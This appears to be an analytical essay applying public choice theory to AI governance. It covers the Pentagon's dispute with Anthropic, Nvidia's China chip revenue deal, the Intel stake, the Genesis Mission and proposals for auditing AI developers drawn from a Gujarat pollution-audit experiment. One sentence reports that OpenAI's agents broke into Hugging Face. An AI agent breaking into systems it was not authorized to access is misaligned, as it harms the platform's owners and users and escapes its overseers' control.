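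These concerns are a good reason for the Pentagon to buy from another supplier, but they don't explain why a company that sells boots to the army should stop using Claude in its accounts department. Losing the Pentagon as a customer would have cost Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million over two years. The company estimated that the full measures would cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. The difference is roughly the extra loss the government caused by acting as more than a customer, and it is the best evidence that officials wanted to punish the company.

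OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break. Altman said the agreement included limits on domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, while Amodei told his staff that the safeguards were "safety theater". If Altman was right, the Department accepted limits from OpenAI close to those it had punished another supplier for seeking. Amodei's account implies instead that the Department chose the supplier that accepted its terms.

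OpenAI gained in either case, but there is no sign that rivals asked for the designation. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, OpenAI and Google employees acting in a personal capacity filed a brief supporting Anthropic, as did four technology trade associations. One of the associations, CCIA, later called the appeals court's decision troubling in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026).

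The dispute could make military AI less safe even if the Pentagon never misuses Claude. A supplier that finds its model is unreliable in a weapon now has a reason to keep quiet, because Anthropic said this about Claude and lost business. The Pentagon would then know less about what it was buying. The September decision lets the Pentagon continue removing Claude from its systems (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). In October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The court had not answered by 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that it would grant the request.

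### A share of Nvidia's sales to China

In April 2025 the administration stopped Nvidia from selling its H20 chip in China, although Nvidia had designed the chip to comply with earlier export controls. In August Trump announced that sales could resume and that Nvidia would pay the government 15 per cent of the proceeds. Nvidia's competitor AMD reportedly accepted the same terms. NPR's *Trump says Nvidia will hand the U.S. 15%* (2025) noted that the president's authority for the arrangement was unclear, and the Constitution forbids taxes on exports.

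The arrangement for the more powerful H200 avoids that problem by taxing imports. In January 2026 the Commerce Department eased its licensing rules for the H200, and Trump imposed a 25 per cent tariff on such chips when they enter the United States on their way to a foreign customer (Mayer Brown, *Administration Policies on Advanced AI Chips Codified, with Reverberations Across AI Ecosystem*, 2026). Nvidia has its chips made in Taiwan, so the government can collect its share at the American border if they pass through the United States before going to China. The tariff rests on Section 232, which allows the president to restrict imports that threaten national security (Congressional Research Service, *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips*).

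Jensen Huang, who negotiated for Nvidia, told members of Congress in December 2026 that Trump had asked for 50 per cent, Huang had offered 15, and they had settled on a rate of 25 (Cameron, 2026, *Trump initially demanded 50% of Nvidia's China chip sales, CEO says*). Huang also described access to China as "a big gift".

Nvidia would agree to pay because without a licence it earns nothing from these sales. If $1 billion of chips brings in $600 million of profit before the charge, Nvidia keeps $450 million when the charge is 15 per cent of revenue, $350 million at 25 per cent and $100 million at 50 per cent, so even the first demand would have left it better off.

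At the agreed rate, the government gets $250 million from each $1 billion of sales. Officials deciding whether to license more chips therefore have a financial reason to approve them, whether or not the chips would help China's military. So far the amounts are small. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in one quarter and then stopped shipping them, according to *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval* (Betz, 2026). A quarter of that is $600 million, less than the federal government spends in an hour.

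The government has also acted against its own financial interest. Since mid-November it has tightened controls on chips, including those in data centres outside China that Chinese companies use remotely, according to BigGo Finance's *Nvidia Discloses That Revenue-Sharing Demand for China Chips Once Reached 50%* (2026). A government that cared mainly about its share of the revenue would have loosened them.

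The H20 deal looks more like rent extraction than the H200 deal does. The administration had itself blocked the H20 a few months before it accepted payment to allow sales again, which resembles McChesney's example of legislators who threaten a tax on beer and then drop it. The ban on chips like the H200 was older, so Nvidia was paying for a new favour, which is closer to Stigler's theory. In both cases the money was for the Treasury, whereas McChesney's legislators collect for their own campaigns. Trump could still gain politically by claiming credit for the revenue.

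Industrial policy could justify selling the chips, for example to keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology, but it would not easily justify a charge that makes the technology more expensive. A charge makes sense if the chips do some harm but not enough to ban them, much as a government might tax pollution instead of prohibiting it. But the rate should then depend on the harm, and nothing in Huang's account suggests that anyone estimated it. The private haggling is therefore better evidence of extraction than the payment itself. However, the final charge was a published tariff and the licensing rule also covers a comparable AMD chip, which both support the policy explanation.

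### The Intel stake

On 7 August 2025 Trump called on Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, to resign because of his connections with Chinese companies. Two weeks later, after the two men met, Intel agreed to sell the government 9.9 per cent of the company for $8.9 billion. The government paid entirely with money it had already awarded Intel: $5.7 billion in unpaid grants under the CHIPS Act, a 2022 law that supports American chip factories, and $3.2 billion from a defence programme.

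The government received about 433 million Intel shares, so each one-dollar rise in the share price adds about $433 million to the value of its stake. It took no board seat and agreed to vote with the directors on most matters, so the conflict of interest is more likely to appear in decisions it makes outside the company. For example, a tariff on imported chips could help Intel while making AI more expensive for everyone else, and an export control could reduce the value of the government's shares.

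Intel had to give up shares for money it expected to receive as grants, soon after Trump had attacked its chief executive. This is consistent with rent extraction. But Intel also got relief from conditions attached to earlier grants, including a duty to share some profits, and taxpayers now gain if the company recovers. Congress had already decided to subsidise Intel's factories. The stake is therefore closer to ordinary industrial policy than the chip charge is, although the way Trump obtained it could make other companies afraid to refuse him. A month later Nvidia agreed to invest $5 billion in Intel, and Huang said the administration had no part in the decision.

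### The Genesis Mission

Trump launched the Genesis Mission by executive order in November 2025. The Department of Energy is linking its national laboratories' supercomputers and data into a single platform. It plans to use the platform to train scientific AI models and build agents that test hypotheses. These are mostly specialised tools, unlike OpenAI's general-purpose models. The mission's stated goal is to double the productivity and impact of American research and engineering within a decade, according to insideHPC's *DOE Awards $320M for Genesis Mission, AI for Science* (2025).

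The first awards, in December 2025, totalled just over $320 million. The department offered another $293 million in March 2026 and chose 278 projects in July (MeriTalk's *DOE Announces First 278 Genesis Mission Projects*). By then, more than 15 agencies had promised over $5 billion, according to the White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026). The Department of War expects to provide more than $1.3 billion in the 2027 financial year.

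A new Office of Artificial Intelligence and Quantum has requested $1.2 billion for 2027, after receiving nothing in 2026, according to the Department of Energy's *FY 2027 Congressional Justification*. This seems to fit Niskanen's model of officials who maximise their budgets, but the department's wider budget does not. The *DOE FY 2027 Budget Brief* requests an overall increase of $4.81 billion. The department's nuclear weapons agency would get about $7.4 billion more, a 29 per cent increase, so the rest of the department's budget would shrink by about $2.6 billion. Those cuts are better explained by a White House that prefers AI and weapons to other energy programmes than by officials seeking the largest possible budget.

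Technology companies gain customers and influence from Genesis. According to slides by the Department of Energy (2026), AMD is a partner in one new supercomputer, and Oracle and Nvidia are partners in two others. IBM will contribute up to $50 million in quantum computing access over five years and will lead one of the projects (GovConWire). Such gifts can also be marketing, since scientists who learn to use a company's machines may want to keep using them. But the companies have equipment the laboratories need. To show favouritism, an investigator would have to compare the winning proposals with the rejected ones. There should be many rejected proposals, because the call for projects drew more than 5,000 applications, according to *The Genesis Mission*, a summary by the consultancy Everglade.

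Genesis combines promotion and safety, which Congress separated when it broke up the Atomic Energy Commission. The executive order makes the energy secretary responsible for both building the platform and keeping it secure. Funding for tools that manage risks to energy systems, a small item in the department's AI budget, would fall from $33.5 million in 2025 to $17.8 million in 2027. This funding concerns the power grid more than the safety of AI models, and other safety work may come under research budgets, so the cut alone does not show neglect of safety.

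Even separate officials might not be independent of the president. After Trump's order of 27 February, the department's nuclear weapons agency told its teams to pause work that used Anthropic's models. The agency had to follow the ban, although Lin found no technical reason for it. Emil Michael, who wrote the memorandum against Anthropic, also announced the Department of War's spending on Genesis, so the same official was judging one AI supplier's risks and promoting wider use of AI.

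The European Union has a similar overlap, because the European Commission's AI Office both enforces the rules for general-purpose models and promotes AI in Europe. The Commission also supports a plan for very large AI data centres called gigafactories, but most of the plan's €30 billion was still unfunded in August 2026, according to Stan (2026) in *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China*. The Commission needs member states and private investors to pay for most of it, so its officials cannot expand the programme on their own. This resembles Miller and Moe's model, in which those who provide the money can bargain with the agency that spends it. The need to secure this funding may also slow a useful programme.

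### Agencies, suppliers or elected leaders

Budget maximization explains little of the American record. The Pentagon gained no money by banning Claude, and the revenue from Nvidia and the shares in Intel do not enlarge the budgets of the officials who negotiated them. Favours to suppliers explain somewhat more, because Nvidia regained access to a market and OpenAI won a contract soon after its rival lost one. But Nvidia had to pay for its access, and technology industry associations opposed the ban on Anthropic.

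Decisions by the president and his appointees explain more than either. Trump personally announced the ban on Anthropic, bargained with Huang and launched Genesis. An elected leader can still make bad policy, and he may have wanted to punish a critic or claim a victory. A fairer test of these decisions is whether he stated a public goal and pursued it through rules that applied to everyone in the same position.

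Genesis does well by that test because its goals are public and researchers competed openly for much of its money. The Intel deal served a goal that Congress had set, but the government negotiated the terms with one company. The chip charge began as a private bargain and only later became a general tariff. Hegseth's requirement that AI suppliers accept any lawful use passes, wise or not, because he applied it to all the Department's AI contracts. His order to contractors to stop doing business with Anthropic fails because it singled out one company and, as Lin found, had no basis in the law he cited.

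This record supports the fear that leaders will use one kind of power to win a dispute in another area more than the fear that agencies will expand. In an argument over contract terms, Hegseth used the government's power to exclude dangerous suppliers, and Trump used export controls to raise revenue. Public choice theorists would expect elections, courts and legislatures to limit such behaviour only if they could see it and act in time. Lin blocked the measures against Anthropic within a month, although the appeals court later upheld one of them. Congress was slower with Nvidia. Its committees published Huang's account of the 50 per cent demand almost eleven months after the tariff took effect.

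## Experiments and proposals on changing the overseer's incentives

If officials and inspectors respond to incentives, a government can try to give them better ones. Many defenders of regulation therefore treat capture as a reason to design oversight well rather than abandon it. Laffont and Tirole showed in a theoretical model how rewards for honest reports could stop a regulator from hiding evidence. Economists have since tested a similar idea on the private auditors who measure factory pollution in the Indian state of Gujarat.

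### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

In 1996 Gujarat's High Court ordered factories with high pollution potential to submit a yearly report from a private auditor, whom each factory chose and paid. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, found that factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit. A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of factory in the study, cost about 40,000 rupees to carry out, so many auditors were evidently not taking all the required samples.

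Together with the state's pollution regulator, the researchers picked 233 of 473 factories at random for a new system and left the other 240 under the old one. The experiment covered 2009 and 2010, and the new system had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, so a factory could not replace one it disliked.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees.
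- Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to remeasure a random 20 per cent of the auditors' readings.
- In the second year, pay depended on how well an auditor's readings matched the engineers'. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Under the old system, auditors falsely reported 29 per cent of readings as within the legal limit. The new system reduced false reports by about 80 per cent. Auditing firms that worked under both systems at once reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement came from the incentives and not from more honest auditors joining the scheme.

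Factories responded by cutting pollution by 28 per cent on average, according to *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* by J-PAL, the research network that ran the study. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and nearly all of it came from the dirtiest factories, so the share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed. The dirtiest factories cut the most because the regulator was most likely to act on honest reports about them. When its own inspectors found pollution above ten times the limit, it threatened closure or cut off the factory's power more than 70 per cent of the time, compared with less than 10 per cent for readings below one and a half times the limit.

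A few very dirty factories strongly affected the average. When Duflo and colleagues capped the top 1 per cent of readings, the estimated reduction fell by almost half, although they had good reasons to think those readings were real. They also cannot say how much each part of the reform contributed, because they introduced the first three together. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests the bonus had its own effect. They expect the parts to work best together, because a factory that picks its auditor will still reward leniency even if someone occasionally checks the readings, and a randomly assigned auditor can still take a bribe if nobody checks.

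### What would be harder with AI

A bonus for accuracy needs an accepted right answer, which AI testers often lack. Two engineers can measure the same chimney and compare numbers. Two teams could also repeat the same test of an AI model's hacking ability, but they might reasonably disagree about how dangerous the result was.

Random checks also deter people less when there are few audits. If the government rechecks 20 per cent of reports, an auditor who fakes ten has an 89 per cent chance of having at least one rechecked, while a tester who fakes reports on two AI models has only a 36 per cent chance. The government could fix this by rechecking most or all of the tests, which it could probably afford for a few dozen models a year.

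Random assignment would also help less with AI, because testers would keep meeting the same three or four developers, whereas each Gujarat auditor could expect to deal with many factories. Testers might also hope to work for one of those developers, and restrictions on later jobs would only partly address the temptation to go easy on a possible employer.

The regulator in the experiment also wanted accurate reports, so the results do not show what happens when an agency would prefer good news, as one with a duty to promote AI might. Even in Gujarat, officials adopted only part of the reform. The regulator's leaders approved it in 2012 and introduced random assignment and fixed fees in 2015, using software to assign auditors so that neither officials nor auditors could choose. But according to 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019), officials had still not started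 the random rechecks four years later. They gave no reason, but 3ie suggests that they lacked staff or money, or that existing auditors influenced them. A public choice theorist would expect the second explanation, since rechecks threaten auditors more than any other part of the reform.

### Ball's competing certifiers

Ball's scheme for competing private regulators has five steps:

1. A legislature creates a commission, which licenses private bodies that have technical skill and are independent of the industry.
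2. Each body publishes standards for safety and security. Developers can apply to a body of their choice or stay out of the scheme.
3. The body audits its clients once a year and can withdraw their certification.
4. Certification protects a developer from lawsuits over harm that users cause by misusing its models. It does not cover reckless or deceitful conduct, or harm that a model causes while the developer itself is using it.
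5. The commission reviews the bodies periodically. It can take away a negligent body's licence, and then all of that body's clients lose their protection.

Ball took much of this from "regulatory markets", an idea from the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. In their version, companies must hire one of several licensed private regulators. The government sets targets, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars, and the private regulators compete to find the cheapest way to meet them. Ball would make participation voluntary and let lawmakers add targets later, when they have more data on harm.

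Targets work better for frequent harms, such as car accidents, than for rare disasters. Suppose the clients of a careful certifier have a 1 per cent chance of causing a disaster each year, and the clients of a lax one have a 3 per cent chance. After ten years, the lax certifier still has a 74 per cent chance of a clean record. *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020) acknowledges two other weaknesses: two or three developers are too few to support a competitive market of regulators, and private regulators may help their clients cheat.

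How the government pays private regulators also matters. *Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) presents a game-theory model in which good testing costs more than lax testing, so private regulators choose to be lax unless the government intervenes. A flat fee makes no difference if the government cannot tell which regulators are good. A bounty for every unsafe company they catch undermines itself. Companies in the model can see how good their regulator is and behave safely if it is good, so a good regulator catches nobody and earns no bounty.

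Bova and colleagues recommend paying regulators unless the government finds that they missed unsafe behaviour. For example, if good testing costs $1 million more than lax testing and the government pays $3 million, a good tester keeps $2 million. A lax tester with an unsafe client keeps $3 million if the government doesn't notice and nothing if it does, so good testing pays better only if the government has more than a one-in-three chance of noticing. Gujarat's bonus likewise rewarded auditors for accuracy, whether the factory was clean or dirty. In the model, a regulatory market with these payments balances safety against over-regulation better than direct government regulation does. But the government still has to be good at spotting dangerous AI, an ability that advocates of private regulation say it lacks.

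Ball's scheme also removes the incentive that liability gives developers to prevent harm. Ball thinks liability doesn't work this way for a technology with so many uses, and points out that victims of telephone fraud cannot sue the telephone company. But if certifiers were lax, the public could lose the deterrent effect of lawsuits and get little in return, which would be strong capture in Carpenter and Moss's terms. One of Ball's variations would reduce this danger by ending the protection from liability above a set amount of damage, such as $500 million.

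### Shopping for the easiest certifier

Developers might choose whichever certifier is easiest to satisfy. Critics of private testing often compare the testers to credit rating agencies, which grade how likely borrowers are to repay. Lorica (2026), in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, notes that banks paid the agencies that rated their securities, and many risky mortgage securities had top grades before the 2008 financial crisis.

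The grades alone do not prove that the agencies were trying to please their customers, because almost everyone misjudged house prices. Duflo and colleagues cite two studies with better evidence. Griffin and Tang found that one agency's surveillance team judged complex debt securities more accurately than the business-oriented team that rated them. Strobl and Xia compared an agency paid by borrowers with one paid by investors, and found that the two disagreed more about a company when the borrower-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake.

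Fear for their reputations did not keep the agencies reliable, even though a handful of them dominated the market. Ball hopes that reputation will help discipline AI developers, who need corporate customers to trust them. But if customers cannot tell a lenient certificate from a strict one, a developer can gain as much from either. Lorica would prefer testers modelled on Underwriters Laboratories, which tests how products fail. But Underwriters Laboratories also charges manufacturers, so the source of a tester's income cannot be the only thing that matters. Insurers notice and pay for the fires that faulty wiring causes, whereas a missed danger in an AI model might stay hidden for years.

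Under Ball's main safeguard, if poor oversight leads to one client's model causing major harm, all of the certifier's clients lose their protection from lawsuits. This gives every developer a reason to avoid a lax certifier. But if a lax certifier saves a developer $15 million a year and the protection is worth $200 million a year, the developer should avoid that certifier only if it adds more than 7.5 percentage points to the yearly chance of losing protection. The commission might also hesitate to close a certifier. If there were only two, closing one could expose half of the industry to lawsuits, including developers that had done nothing wrong.

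Gujarat's old system had almost the same safeguard. The regulator could ban an auditor who filed an inaccurate report and cancel that auditor's reports on other factories. Auditors still falsified more than a quarter of their readings, probably because officials hardly looked at the reports. The effectiveness of the threat in Ball's scheme would likewise depend on how often the commission checked the certifiers' work. He also proposes safeguards such as making certifiers' staff sell their shares in AI companies and limiting how many staff come from the industry. These would reduce personal conflicts of interest, but certifiers would still need AI companies as customers.

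In September 2026 California enacted a milder version of the idea, SB 813. The bill's official source was Fathom, an organisation where Ball was a fellow (California Office of Senate Floor Analyses, *SB 813*, 2026). Under the final text (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026), a state agency will designate "independent verification organizations", which developers may choose to hire. These organisations may charge developers market rates, but their fee may not depend on what they find. Their audits are relevant evidence in a lawsuit but do not decide it, whereas an earlier version of the bill might have given certified developers some protection in court (LegiPlex, *California Senate Bill SB813*).

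| | Gujarat, old system | Gujarat, new system | Ball's proposal | SB 813 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the overseer | Factory | Nobody (random) | Developer | Developer |
| Who pays | Factory | Central fund | Private money, details left open | Developer, regardless of the result |
| Who checks the overseer | Officials, barely | Independent engineers | Commission, in periodic reviews | State agency, with no required retests |
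| Penalty for bad work | Ban, and cancelled reports | Lower pay, and perhaps a ban | Lost licence, and clients lose protection | Lost designation |

Ball's proposal and SB 813 both let the company choose its overseer, which is what made leniency profitable in Gujarat. A fixed fee stops a developer from paying more for a good result, but the developer can still hire a different overseer the next year. Illinois will soon require frontier developers to hire independent auditors, according to *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026). If each developer chooses its own auditor, the same problem will arise there.

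Testers can depend on developers for more than fees. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR investigated using about $400,000 in computing credits that OpenAI supplied for free, according to *California is deciding who may verify AI*. A public fund could have paid for the computing instead, though the gift does not show that METR was lenient.

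A government could license several certifiers, as Ball wants, but assign them to developers at random, pay them from a levy on the industry and retest some of the models. This would remove certifiers' main reason to be lenient. They would still compete for licences, but they could no longer win clients by being cheaper or more inventive, which is much of what Ball values in competition. Changing certifiers often would also be wasteful, since each one needs time to learn how a developer's systems work. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments in such cases.

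### Limits on officials

Ball would not give his commission broad power to write rules, partly to prevent political interference. Legislatures can also limit officials who regulate AI directly. The main proposals differ in which incentives they change.

Publishing criteria reduces what officials can gain from vague rules, and lets rivals object if a company gets an exception. SB 813 requires California's agency to publish its criteria, whereas the White House has kept its framework for testing models secret. But publication does not ensure truthful reporting. Gujarat's limit on smoke particles was public, and under the old system auditors put 73 per cent of their readings just below it, while only 19 per cent of the engineers' readings fell in that range.

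Judicial review gives officials a reason to gather evidence before they act, because a judge may demand to see it. Courts can also push a passive regulator to do its job. In 2010 manufacturers asked the Gujarat High Court to end the audits, complaining that the regulator never used them. The court kept the audits and ordered the regulator to act on the reports, according to Harvard Kennedy School (2016). However, the reform of the audits later had to wait three years for the court's approval.

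The threat of lawsuits could also lead officials who want to stay out of court to approve too many AI models. A developer can sue as soon as officials block its model, while people whom an approved model may harm usually have no injury to show a judge yet.

A time limit on emergency powers requires officials to justify continuing an order, rather than leaving the company to persuade them to lift it. The limit also reduces what officials could extract in return for lifting the order. If a suspension costs a company $10 million a day and the company expects it to last 100 days, it would pay up to $1 billion to end it at once. With a firm 14-day limit, it would pay at most $140 million.

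Such a limit would have required the Commerce Department to justify its order against Anthropic by 26 June 2026, four days before the department lifted the controls. The limit would achieve little if officials could renew their own orders indefinitely, but a danger may last longer than two weeks, so a court or another outside body would need the power to approve extensions.

Ramzanali and Lenhart want Congress to create a new expert agency. In their view, the government has built up "regulatory debt" by applying old laws to technologies and companies those laws were not meant for, as it has with export controls on AI models. The agency would enforce rules on safety testing and transparency, encourage competition, and protect data from surveillance and theft.

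They doubt that industry self-regulation could replace it. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed an AI version of the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) in summer 2026, and Altman and Musk praised the idea. Ramzanali and Lenhart reply that FINRA works only because it enforces federal securities laws under the SEC's supervision.

An expert agency could change two incentives. Staff who could test models themselves would depend less on developers for information, and officials whose careers depended on a safety law would have a reason to enforce it. But after *Trump v. Slaughter*, the president could probably dismiss the agency's head at will, which would give the head a reason to please the White House. If the agency also had to encourage competition, it might excuse a struggling newcomer from an expensive safety test. Congress removed a more serious conflict of this kind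 when it split the Atomic Energy Commission. An agency with such a broad mandate could also become the chokepoint that Ball warned about.

Hiring more inspectors may not be enough. The Gujarat research also covered more frequent state inspections, which brought only a modest improvement at a high cost, according to a summary on Grantome, a database of research grants. Officials had to inspect and threaten many more factories to get a few to clean up. This would be less of a problem with a handful of AI developers, but the agency would still have to stop its inspectors from going easy on them. It could borrow Gujarat's methods by choosing at random who tests each model and having a second team repeat some of the tests. The second team should not be hoping for jobs at the same companies as the first.
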